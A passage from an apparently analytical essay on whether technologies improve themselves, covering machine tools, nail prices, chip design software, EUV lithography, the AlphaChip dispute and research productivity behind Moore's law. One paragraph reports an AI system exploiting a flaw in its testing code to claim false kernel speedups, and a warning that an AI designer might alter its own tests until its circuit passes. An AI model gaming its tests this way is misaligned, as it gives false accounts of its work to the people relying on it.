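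| High-speed steel, from 1900 | 90 | 28 | 78 |
| Tungsten carbide, from 1929 | 150 | 17 | 67 |
| Ceramics, from the 1950s | 650 | 4 | 54 |

Cutting speed rose 26-fold in about 55 years, an average of 6% a year, but the increase came in three jumps. The size of the later jumps is uncertain, because engineers in the Second World War were already using carbide to cut steel at up to 1,000 feet a minute. Duke and Brand also give several thousand feet a minute for diamond edges, but diamond wears quickly on hot steel, so these speeds mostly helped people who cut aluminium and other materials.

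Machinists couldn't get the full benefit of a new cutting material by fitting it to an old lathe. Rosenberg says lathes built for carbon steel were too weak and slow for high-speed steel, so makers redesigned them with heavier beds, stronger feeds and gear levers for changing speed. Carbide also needed better machines. *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983) reports that Krupp adapted carbide for machine tools in 1928, but that American machines weren't powerful and rigid enough to use it well until 1939, a delay partly due to the Depression. The average machine tool had 11.9 horsepower in 1938 and 50 in 1958. Some of the extra speed therefore came from bigger machines that used more power.

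### When cutting stopped being the main cost

A machinist also has to clamp the part, set the tool, measure the work and replace worn edges. The last column of the table gives times for the whole job if these tasks take 50 minutes with every tool material. High-speed steel nearly halves that time. Ceramics increase cutting speed by more but save only a fifth of the time, and after that, even instant cutting would save only 7%.

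In practice, the share of production time spent cutting varied from part to part, so faster cutting didn't stop mattering on any single date. Even in the early days of high-speed steel, some of the largest gains came from other changes. To keep up with Henry Ford's assembly line, E. P. Bullard built a machine that reduced the time to make a flywheel from 18 minutes to about one, largely by working on several pieces at once.

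By the 1960s the most important advance was *numerical control*, in which instructions on punched tape position the tool. It mainly saved time between cuts. Duke and Brand report that automatic tool changes took a few seconds, compared with several minutes for an operator. According to American Machinist, a trade magazine, one numerically controlled machine could do the work of 8 to 10 manual ones, but the price of the average machine at least quadrupled. A factory therefore got at most about two and a half times as much work per dollar spent on machines, not counting any savings on wages.

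Machine-tool makers gained little from their own products. Duke and Brand found that the industry's output per hour rose by 1.1% a year between 1958 and 1980, compared with 2.8% in American manufacturing as a whole. Toolmakers built complicated machines in small batches, so they couldn't use machine tools for mass production as car makers could. They also kept skilled workers on during slumps, which lowered output per hour, and 40% of their own machine tools were more than 20 years old. Output figures may miss some improvements in what the machines could do. Even so, the last step in the feedback loop, from better machine tools to cheaper machine tools, looks weak.

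### What happened to the price of nails

The price of nails shows how much of this progress reached a finished product. Nails have changed little since the 1600s, so their price is easier to compare over time than the price of a lathe or a car. *The Price of Nails since 1695* (Sichel, 2021) combines prices from the records of Greenwich Hospital in England with American wholesale prices, factory prices and government statistics.

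Nails were priced by weight, so he converted each price into the cost of a single two-inch nail. A pound contained about 85 hand-forged nails or nails cut from iron strip, but 150 of the thinner wire nails that replaced them, so wire nails cost less per nail even though they cost more per pound. When one type replaced another, he joined the two price series by assuming that the difference in price reflected the difference in quality. Finally, he adjusted for changes in consumer prices.

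Real prices were broadly flat in the 1700s, then fell by about 90% by the middle of the twentieth century, around 1.5% a year. Sichel split the changes into the effects of wages, materials, energy, equipment and purchased services, and attributed the remainder to manufacturing productivity. The table gives the two largest causes of the fall, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Yearly change in real price | Effect of productivity | Effect of material prices |
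|---|---|---|---|
| 1791–1820 | −0.4% | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| 1821–1860 | −1.9% | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| 1861–1880 | +0.5% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1881–1930 | −2.9% | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| 1931–2018 | +1.6% | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Productivity was the largest cause of the fall, and cheaper iron and steel also helped. But progress came in two bursts, with almost none in the twenty years between them.

The price of a nail fell far less than the time workers spent making it. A smith needed about a minute to forge one, while Sichel estimates that a worker minding seven modern machines makes 3,500 a minute. Labour was only about a third of the cost of a nail in 1790, so free labour alone would have cut the price by only about a third.

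Better machine tools could have made nail machines cheaper, but equipment was only about a tenth of the cost of nails. Sichel calculates that even if equipment prices had fallen 4 percentage points a year faster than in his data, that would explain only 0.4 points of the yearly fall in nail prices. Better machine tools could also have improved the nail machines, which would count as productivity. But Atack, Margo and Rhode, whom Sichel cites, attribute only about a third of the productivity gain in American manufacturing between 1813 and 1897 to mechanisation itself. Much of the rest came from changes such as dividing work into more specialised jobs.

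After 1930 the recorded price of nails rose roughly fourfold. Steel became more expensive, and measured productivity fell, although factories probably did not get worse at making nails. Sichel argues that the record stopped tracking the same type of nail. Imports rose to about 70% of the American market by the 1980s, and the remaining American makers moved to more expensive specialised nails. An import price series that covered nails, screws and bolts, and later broader groups of metal goods, fell by nearly 60% between 1974 and 2018. The reversal is therefore partly real and partly a result of the change in products.

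Builders also saved carpenters' time by using nail guns. Sichel estimates that in 2020 buying and driving a nail cost 7.7 cents with a hammer and 3.6 cents with a nail gun, even though nails for the gun cost twice as much.

### Carrying solutions between industries

Factories that made very different products often needed the same few operations, such as turning, drilling, milling and grinding. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, traced how methods developed for one product spread to others through the firms that built the machines. Gunmakers were early users of milling machines, which cut with a rotating toothed wheel, and turret lathes, which hold several tools on a turning head. Sewing-machine factories then adopted and improved them. Bicycle makers needed accurately ground ball bearings. They also shaped wheel hubs on turret lathes that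 were later used to make crankpins for locomotives. After 1900, car makers bought 25 to 30% of all machine tools.

The oil-tube drill, which carries oil to its cutting edge, similarly passed from gunmaking to bicycle making. By the 1890s bicycle makers could shape the outside of a wheel hub faster than they could drill the inside. They solved this problem by adopting the drill, which gunmakers had used to bore barrels. Rosenberg argues that bottlenecks like this directed engineers to the next useful improvement, and that their solutions often went further than the original problem required.

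Some toolmakers used their own tools. Brown and Sharpe, a Rhode Island firm, made sewing machines as well as machine tools. It could test a new milling machine in its own factory before selling it, much as Engelbart's team used its own software.

This trade helped to pay for shared know-how. Suppose a new machine costs $10,000 to design and would save a gunmaker $6,000. He won't pay for the design on his own. But a toolmaker could sell him the machine for $5,000 more than it costs to build, and sell it to a sewing-machine factory and a bicycle factory for $3,000 more each. That brings in $11,000, which covers the design and leaves a profit. Customers in several industries then share the cost of the design without needing an agreement with each other.

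Toolmakers could not charge everyone who benefited from their improvements. In the late nineteenth century, many Cincinnati firms bought one lathe from a good maker and built copies of it, and mechanics who left Brown and Sharpe started their own firms. In 1909 a court rejected Bethlehem's patents on high-speed steel, which left other firms free to use the process. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, emphasises Rosenberg's idea that competing toolmakers built up a pool of knowledge through collective learning. Richter, in *Technology and Knowledge Transfer in the Machine Tool Industry*, describes an extraordinary exchange of knowledge between American and German makers from 1870 to 1930.

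Governments paid for some of the most expensive early steps. Carlsson traces the American system of interchangeable parts to arms factories, including the government armouries at Springfield and Harpers Ferry. Numerical control began with a proposed Air Force plane whose wings had to be milled from thick slabs of aluminium, and the Air Force funded much of the technology's development. Makers of clocks, sewing machines and cars later used methods that the military had helped pay for.

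## Chips used to design and make chips

Numerical control used electronics to cut metal, but better metal-cutting did little to improve the electronics. Chips contribute more directly to their own improvement, because engineers use computers for almost every step of designing a chip and for many steps of making one. How much a faster chip speeds up work on its successor depends on how much of that work is calculation.

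A chip holds *transistors*, which are tiny electrical switches, and layers of metal wires that connect them. Designers decide which circuits the chip needs and where each one goes. A *mask* is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. In *lithography*, a machine projects this pattern onto a *wafer*, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern, add material or change the silicon's electrical properties, and the factory repeats the process with the next mask.

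### From drawing boards to design software

Intel's 4004 microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Its designers drew the layout by hand, technicians cut the shapes out of large sheets of red film, and cameras shrank the resulting patterns to the size of the chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, so checking them at one per second would take a person about 2,500 years.

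Designers now use a language that resembles computer code to describe what a circuit should do. Software turns the description into *gates*, small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation, then arranges and connects them. Other software checks that the layout matches the description and that signals arrive on time.

*Design* (2001) gives estimates of how much this helped. It is a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which chip companies jointly set out their future needs. The research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated how many gates one designer could complete in a year.

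| Year | New method | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Software that places and connects gates | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who each handle more stages | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small circuit blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large circuit blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Tightly integrated design software | 91,000 |

Design productivity rose 23-fold in eleven years, or 33% a year. Reusing old blocks multiplied it by about six, and all other improvements combined multiplied it by less than four, or about 13% a year. Reuse is also a feedback loop, because old designs go into new ones, but it depends more on engineers' past work than on faster computers. These figures are rough, and a Japanese working group's estimate of productivity in 1999 was about six times as high.

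The roadmap also estimated that a chip for a handheld device cost $15 million to design in 2001, and would have cost $342 million without the new methods. This comparison adds no new evidence, because its ratio is the 23-fold productivity gain expressed in dollars. ITRS's *Design* (2011) made the same comparison for a newer chip, estimating $25.7 million with new methods and about $7.7 billion without them, though no company would have paid that much to design such a chip.

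### Did designers keep up?

In the 1990s the chip industry feared that designers' productivity would not keep up with the complexity of chips. Spencer and Seitz (1997), in *Engines of Progress*, put annual growth at about 60% for chip complexity and about 20% for designers' productivity. At those rates, over ten years chips would become 110 times as complex and each designer about six times as productive, so a design team would have to grow 18-fold.

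Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, described a 1997 industry warning that chip complexity was growing by 40% a year and design productivity by 20%, and reported that the industry had never felt the effects of this gap. If productivity grew by 33% a year, as in the table, design teams would have to be nearly eight times as large after eleven years if complexity grew by 60% a year, but less than twice as large if it grew by 40%.

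Designers also avoided some of the extra work by filling larger chips with memory and copies of the same processor, which need little new design. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* reports a 2020 survey which found that chips had grown and design times had shortened, while team sizes stayed about the same. It attributes this to reuse and better tools.

Checking designs for errors was harder to speed up. A circuit with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible states, and each further bit doubles the number. A computer a thousand times as fast could check every state of a circuit with only about ten more bits. Engineers instead test a sample of cases and prove that certain faults cannot occur. By 2011 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors described checking as a bottleneck of "crisis proportions".

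Surveys show that a shrinking share of chip projects succeed at the first attempt. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, about 30% of projects once produced a chip that worked without another round of design and manufacture. The share fell to 24%, then to 14% in the 2024 survey. It was 5% in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

The survey's organisers changed how they recruited people in 2024, which may explain part of the earlier fall. The 2026 figure of 5% represents only about 16 of 320 people, many of whom worked on complicated AI chips. Chips also now include more software and security features that can fail, so the decline doesn't mean that checking tools got worse. But Siemens EDA also found that checking took about half of project time, so projects would be only about twice as fast even if software did all the other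 work instantly.

The cost of designing a whole chip also kept rising. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* cites estimates that this cost almost triples between two recent generations of chips, 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre. The design loop made each engineer far more productive, but the growing complexity of chips offset the gain.

### Simulating transistors and manufacturing steps

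Engineers also simulate transistors that nobody has made yet. They enter the shape and materials, and software calculates how current will flow. Other programs predict the result of a manufacturing step, such as how far added atoms will spread through hot silicon. Good predictions let engineers reject a poor design without spending weeks making test wafers.

How much time this saves is hard to establish from public evidence. In an NVIDIA announcement, Jeff Wu, who directs such simulation at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said he expected graphics processors to make process development faster and cheaper. He was speaking as a customer about future savings, not measured ones. Simulation is also least reliable for unfamiliar materials, where engineers need it most, because they adjust their models to fit measurements and so must first make samples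 and measure them.

### Calculating the masks

Light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, an effect called *diffraction*. For many layers, chip makers use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) to print lines less than 40 nanometres wide. At that scale, a square on the mask prints as a rounded blob and a line comes out too short. Software therefore distorts the mask to compensate. It predicts what the mask will print, compares the result with the intended pattern, moves the edges of the shapes on the mask, and repeats.

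Calculating a typical set of masks can take 30 million hours of processor time or more, according to eeNews Europe, which is about a month on 40,000 processors. NVIDIA reported that, in tests with TSMC, its cuLitho software, which runs on graphics processors, was 45 times faster for curved mask shapes and nearly 60 times faster for rectangular ones. TSMC began moving cuLitho into production in 2024. TSMC manufactures the H100 using 89 masks, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*, and H100s can calculate the masks for later chips, which makes the loop unusually short.

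All these figures come from Nvidia, which sells the processors, or from its partners. Even by these figures, the gain is smaller outside the calculation itself. Nvidia advertises a 40-fold speed-up in the calculation but only three to five times as many masks a day. It also claims that masks that took two weeks can be ready overnight. If a chip takes a year to design and three months to manufacture, saving two weeks shortens the total time by about 3%.

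Faster calculation can also produce better masks, because curved shapes print more accurately but take much longer to calculate. NVIDIA reports that generative AI doubles the speed again by proposing a nearly finished mask, which slower methods based on physics then correct. However good the mask is, the light's wavelength and the lens still limit how fine the printed detail can be.

### Controlling and inspecting the machines

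In the factory, computers use measurements to adjust the machines. If a machine deposits a film 2% too thick, control software can shorten the next run by about 2%. Inspection machines take pictures of the wafers, and software compares repeated patterns to find faults.

Small errors matter because making an advanced chip can take a thousand steps. If each step spoiled one chip in 1,000, only 37% would survive them all, compared with about 90% if each step spoiled one in 10,000. Faster computers help analyse inspection images, but factories still have to capture those images. An electron beam shows finer detail than light, but it scans so slowly that factories can inspect only small samples this way. Chip makers usually keep their failure rates secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of their progress came from better computing.

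### The dispute over AlphaChip

The best-known attempt to use AI in this loop is in chip layout. Large blocks of memory are hard to arrange because moving one changes the wires to all the others. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Google researchers, describes a program, later named AlphaChip, that places blocks one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and learns to score higher. The human team in their comparison had spent several weeks on its layout. In 2021 the researchers reported in *Nature* that their program could match or beat human layouts in under six hours.

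Google used AlphaChip for its own AI chips, called TPUs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, and report that the program's lead over human experts grew each time. One would hope for a growing lead from a program that learns from earlier chips, but Google made these comparisons itself, on designs that outsiders can't examine.

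In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared the public version of the program with *simulated annealing*, an older method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that improve it. Goldie and colleagues objected that the critics' original test left out the program's training on earlier designs, gave it too little computing power, stopped too soon and used outdated manufacturing processes.

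By November 2025 Cheng and colleagues had repeated the work, starting from Google's trained model, doubling the recommended training time and adding more modern designs. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, but AlphaChip did better in six of nine on an overall measure of how late signals arrived. On the larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases, taking less than 12 hours on each. For one processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing about 900 and a commercial program fewer than three.

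Both sides had an interest in the result, since Kahng had helped develop one of the methods that Google claimed to have beaten. *Nature* investigated the original paper and upheld it in 2024, adding an addendum. But the data and code are still not fully public, so nobody outside Google can repeat the original experiment. On public designs, methods that need less computation usually did as well as AlphaChip or better. AlphaChip may still do better on Google's own chips, though arranging blocks is only one step in designing them.

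### AI that proposes circuits and code

In May 2025 Google announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to computer code and keeps those that score well in automatic tests. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. By Google's own figures, it also made one *kernel*, a short program for a heavily used calculation, 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The kernel would have taken up only about 5% of training time, so a large gain on this step was a small gain on the whole job.

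Automatic tests can also mislead. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had made some kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that the results were wrong, and the company admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing code. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) warns that an AI system designing chips might similarly keep changing its own test until its circuit passes.

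Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip-design software, offer AI systems that write or check parts of a design. Synopsys claims that its AI can turn an idea into a checked circuit description up to 50 times faster. Wang points out that such figures cover selected tasks, with different starting points and standards, and don't measure the time it takes to deliver a chip. An AI system can also propose circuits faster than engineers and their computers can check them.

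Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence (2026), which aims to use AI to design the chips that AI runs on. The company raised $300 million in January 2026, when it had no commercial chip, according to CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. In October, Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) quoted Goldie on what would become possible if a chip took a week to design instead of six months to two years.

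Suppose design time did fall from a year to a week, and the factory still needed three months to make the chip. The total would drop from 15 months to a little over three, almost a fivefold gain. If the first version failed and the factory had to make a second, the gain would be less than threefold, even if correcting the design took no time. Companies would get many more kinds of chip, but the factory would still make them with the same transistors, because better transistors need new machines and materials.

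### Thirty years of extreme ultraviolet light

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print depends on two things: the wavelength of its light and its *numerical aperture*, a measure of how wide a cone of light its lens or mirrors can gather. For evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure:

narrowest line = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

| Machine | Wavelength, nm | Numerical aperture | Narrowest line, nm |
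|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, lens in air | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| Deep ultraviolet, water under the lens | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |
| EUV with larger mirrors | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6 |

These are theoretical limits, and factories print somewhat wider lines. For years chip makers got around the second limit by using two or more masks for one layer, printing new lines between the existing ones. Each extra mask added cost and had to line up almost perfectly with the others, so a shorter wavelength became more attractive.

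EUV light is difficult to make and control. In today's machines, a laser hits about 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second and turns each one into a hot gas of charged particles that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. It reflects about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections.

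In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, reported printing patterns with mirrors and light of roughly this wavelength. American laboratories and chip makers took up the idea in the following decade. The Dutch company ASML delivered prototype machines in 2006, but factories did not use EUV for mass production until about 2019. The light source was one of the main obstacles. Around 2010 it produced about 10 watts, but factories needed about 250 to expose wafers quickly enough. ASML reached that level around 2017. Engineers also had to keep tin off the mirrors, make masks almost free of defects and find coatings that responded properly to the light.

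Between 1986 and 2019, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose more than ten-thousandfold. Engineers used the extra computing power to simulate the hot tin, design the mirrors and time the laser, and they probably could not have built the machine without it. The work still took 33 years, because they had to build and test each new source, mask and coating to see what failed.

Lithography machines are also extremely expensive. An Nvidia executive described one to DCD, a trade publication, as a "$300 million camera" that still lacked the resolution to print a chip's smallest shapes without corrected masks. ASML's newest model reportedly costs closer to $400 million.

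### Running out of atoms

Shorter wavelengths make random defects more likely. An EUV *photon*, or particle of light, carries about 14 times as much energy as one from a 193-nanometre machine, so the same amount of energy is delivered by about a fourteenth as many photons. By chance, some spots receive too few and others too many, which can break a wire or join two that should be separate. Using more light reduces this unevenness, but requires a longer exposure or a stronger source.

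Transistors also have limits that lithography cannot remove. Spencer and Seitz explain the rule that engineers followed from the 1970s: if they made a transistor half as long and halved its voltage, the electric field stayed the same and the transistor switched faster. By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because the transistors leaked too much current when switched off. Without lower voltages, faster chips overheated, so chip makers largely stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

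The insulation inside the transistor had also become so thin, at about 1.2 nanometres or roughly five atoms, that electrons were leaking through it. In 2007 Intel switched to a material containing hafnium, which could be thicker and still have the same electrical effect. Intel later changed the transistor's shape too, and from 2011 built it as an upright fin with the *gate*, the part that switches the current, on three sides. In 2022 Samsung began mass-producing transistors with the gate all the way round.

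Chip progress depends less on shrinking transistors than generation names such as "2-nanometre" suggest. No important part of the transistor is 2 nanometres long, and neighbouring gates are still more than 40 nanometres apart. Memory makers now stack cells in hundreds of layers, and processor makers join several smaller chips in one package. These methods add transistors without shrinking them, but each extra layer or chip needs more manufacturing and can trap heat.

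### Factories and waiting

New processes also need new factories. Spencer and Seitz report that Intel built its first factory for less than $5 million in 1970 and that a new one would cost about $2 billion by 2000, an increase of 22% a year. The most advanced factories now cost over $20 billion. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. Computers helped plan the building, but crews still had to pour the concrete, install the machines and test the supplies of gas and very pure water.

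After a chip factory is built, engineers still need time to learn how to run it well. A wafer can take about three months to pass through the factory, so engineers who change an early step may wait that long to see how the finished chips perform. They save time by testing a few steps at a time and running several experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result can't start until that result is in. Engineers also need months of use to discover which machine parts wear out or shed particles.

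New materials must last for years inside a working chip. Engineers speed up ageing by running test chips hot and at high voltage, often for 1,000 hours (about six weeks). If a metal wire breaks or an insulator fails near the end of the test, they have to change the material or the process, make new wafers and start again.

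## The research effort behind Moore's law

Chip makers dealt with slow tests and random defects partly by paying more people to work on these problems, so their progress came from some mixture of better tools and more research. Companies' accounts show what they spent on research, so economists can compare that spending with how fast chips improved.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. The National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) attributes the slower pace to the difficulty of designing chips rather than making them. Transistor counts have stayed close to the two-year pace, doubling 25 times in the 51 years between Intel's 4004 and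 Nvidia's H100.

Doublings can come at a steady pace even if some are harder than others. According to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), the economist Kenneth Flamm suggested that Moore's law might have been a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A company that expected its rivals to double on schedule had to spend whatever it took to keep up.

### How much the research effort grew

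Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether a constant number of researchers could have sustained the doublings. Their 2017 working paper of the same title explains the calculation in detail. They added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. Some of these firms, such as IBM and Toshiba, also made many other products, so the economists estimated each one's research spending on chips from the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors.

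They then divided total spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. If the firms spent $100 million in a year when such a man earned $50,000, that counted as 2,000 researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment. Dividing by pay also adjusts for ability to some extent, because a less able researcher usually costs less and so counts for less.

Measured this way, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. The economists assumed that chips improved at a steady, continuously compounded rate of 35% a year, which equals an annual rise of about 41%, or a doubling every two years. Since it took 18 times the effort to produce the same percentage improvement, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years.

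### What this says about the feedback loop

Over those 43 years the transistor count doubled 21.5 times, while research effort doubled 4.2 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count, a return to research of about 5. If twice the effort produces twice the improvement, so that the power *m* is 1, then a return of 5 implies that *n*, the power on the existing level of technology, is about 0.8.

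The table gives estimates, based on these values, of the factor by which the transistor count would have grown between 1971 and 2014 with and without the extra effort, and with and without the feedback.

| | Effort stays at its 1971 level | Effort rises 18-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Past progress has no effect on new gains (*n* = 0) | 16 | 90 |
| Past progress helps as much as estimated (*n* = 0.8) | 1,000 | 3 million |

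The feedback was strong, but not strong enough to keep up the pace on its own. If research effort hadn't grown, chips in 2014 would have had about as many transistors as real chips had in 1991, and their percentage rate of improvement would have fallen by about three-quarters. With the extra effort but no feedback, the transistor count would have risen only 90-fold.

Better chips also brought in money for research. Research effort grew by about 0.2% for every 1% rise in the transistor count. If chip sales paid for all of that growth, the wider loop had a strength of 0.8 + 0.2, or 1, which is just enough for compounding. This sum is always 1 when the percentage growth rate is steady, so it isn't separate evidence. But the industry had to double its number of researchers every ten years, so its progress was not self-sustaining.

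These estimates already include the help researchers got from better chips. Suppose a laboratory spends the same amount every year for ten years, wages stay level, and its computers become 30 times as fast for the same price. Its measured effort doesn't change, so any extra progress from the faster computers counts as higher research productivity. Buying more computers would raise spending, so it would count as more effort. The industry's research productivity fell 18-fold even with the help of better chips, and would presumably have fallen further without it.

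But the power of 0.8 doesn't measure how much of the feedback came from computers. If engineers make every part of a chip 30% narrower, they can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. That would have added about 2,300 transistors to a chip in 1971 and billions in 2014, whatever tools the engineers used.

### Changing what counts as effort

Some of the companies' research had little to do with packing more transistors onto a chip. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with other ways of counting research effort. The last two columns of the table show their results converted into a return to research and a value of *n*.

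| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Return to research | *n*, if *m* is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 | 0.81 |
| Every firm weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 7.2 | 0.86 |
| The same, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 6.2 | 0.84 |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 | 0.78 |
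| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 2.5 | 0.61 |

The Intel figure mostly reflects the company's growth from small to large. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth is a poor measure of how much effort the doublings required. In the other rows, *n* is between 0.78 and 0.86.

The estimate would also change if researchers duplicated each other's work. Bloom and colleagues tried setting *m* to 0.75, so that twice the effort brings only 1.7 times the improvement. With that value, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, and *n* is 0.85. If *m* were 0.5, *n* would be 0.9. But *n* stays below 1 as long as extra effort helps at all, because the industry needed growing effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

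Research outside these companies, in lasers or materials science for example, might also improve chips without appearing in a chip maker's accounts. Bloom and colleagues point out that such spillovers raise measured research productivity, so they could explain its fall only if they were larger in the 1970s than later. The researchers knew of no evidence that they were. Spillovers could still make the industry's return to its own research look higher than it was.

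### Other ways to measure a better chip

Bloom and colleagues used the number of transistors on a chip, although people often describe Moore's law as a law about density. Chips have also become larger, from about 12 square millimetres for the 4004 to 814 for the H100, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only 19 times in 51 years, or once every 2.7 years. If effort kept growing at 6.8% a year after 2014, the return for density is about 3.8 and *n* is about 0.74.

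One could also measure progress by how fine the pattern on a chip is. Halving the width of every line fits four times as many transistors into the same area, so fineness improves half as fast as density. This halves the return again and lowers *n* to about 0.5. The exact value of *n* therefore depends partly on the measure used, but it is below 1 for all three.

The price record is less steady. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) reports that in the 1990s, when prices were falling fastest, the price of a given level of chip performance fell by more than half every year. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every year, twice the pace of Moore's law. A return calculated from those years alone would be about 10.

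Chip prices fell quickly in the late 1990s but more slowly after 2001. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) examines why. Chip prices, like the prices of early printed books, depend on profit margins as well as technology, so a slower fall doesn't necessarily mean slower technical progress.

Economists later disagreed about whether the decline in prices had slowed. By the early 2010s the official American index showed processor prices hardly falling. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the index had become misleading because Intel no longer cut the prices of older models when it brought out better ones. An index that follows each model's price then misses what buyers gain by switching to a new model. Flamm thought at least part of the slowdown was real. This disagreement makes prices a poor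 basis for calculating a return to research, because that calculation requires a long period of steady change.

Growth in the speed of a single processor slowed much more clearly. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their textbook *Computer Architecture*, put it at about 50% a year from the mid-1980s to 2003 and under 5% by the late 2010s. By this measure, progress stopped compounding even though companies kept spending heavily on research. Software that can split its work among many processors, as AI programs do, avoided much of this slowdown.

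### Is a later doubling a larger achievement?

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1973 and billions in 2014. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary from an American economics institute, says chips are about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and suggests it is unsurprising that doubling their density again takes many more researchers. On this view, constant percentage growth is a convenient assumption for economists but an arbitrary standard for engineers.

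Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) made the objection more precise in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They calculate that chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, while the number of researchers had grown 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, each researcher had become 64,000 times as productive, but if each idea adds a fixed percentage, each researcher had become one-eighteenth as productive.

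The two calculations are consistent. When *n* is between 0 and 1, the absolute gain per researcher rises while the percentage gain falls. Counting transistors is a reasonable way to judge whether chip researchers achieved more in 2014 than in 1971. But whether a loop can sustain compounding progress depends on percentage gains, so Bloom and colleagues chose the right measure for that question.

Bloom and colleagues had already conceded that ideas have no natural unit, and that their title, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", would have been more accurate as a question about exponential growth. In their September 2021 reply to Guzey and colleagues, they said they focused on exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They added that if an industry achieves only constant absolute gains, exponential growth there has certainly become harder.

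### Could effective effort have stayed flat?

Guzey and colleagues also tried to lower the estimate of an 18-fold rise in research effort. Bloom and colleagues had already found that weighting research by patents cuts the rise to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then supposed that half of the remaining semiconductor research concerned other products, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a fourfold rise. If the average researcher also produced only a quarter as many ideas as in the 1970s, because the most gifted people had gone into software, effective effort would not have grown. Steady doubling would then imply an *n* of 1 and a self-sustaining loop.

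Only the cut from 18 to 8 comes from chip-industry data. Guzey and colleagues estimated the loss of talent by extrapolating from studies of mathematically gifted young people, and they find it extremely unlikely that effort stayed constant. But their point that pay can understate talent is fair. Steve Wozniak, who later designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. If someone like him left, an estimate of effort based on dividing spending by average pay would barely change.

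Canceling the rest of the increase would still take an enormous loss of talent. Bloom and colleagues replied that their critics would have to believe that, adjusted for quality, no more researchers were working on Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975. Even if we accept the fourfold rise, the return to research is about 11 and *n* is about 0.9, so progress would still have slowed under constant effort.

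### Did ideas get harder to find, or harder to use?

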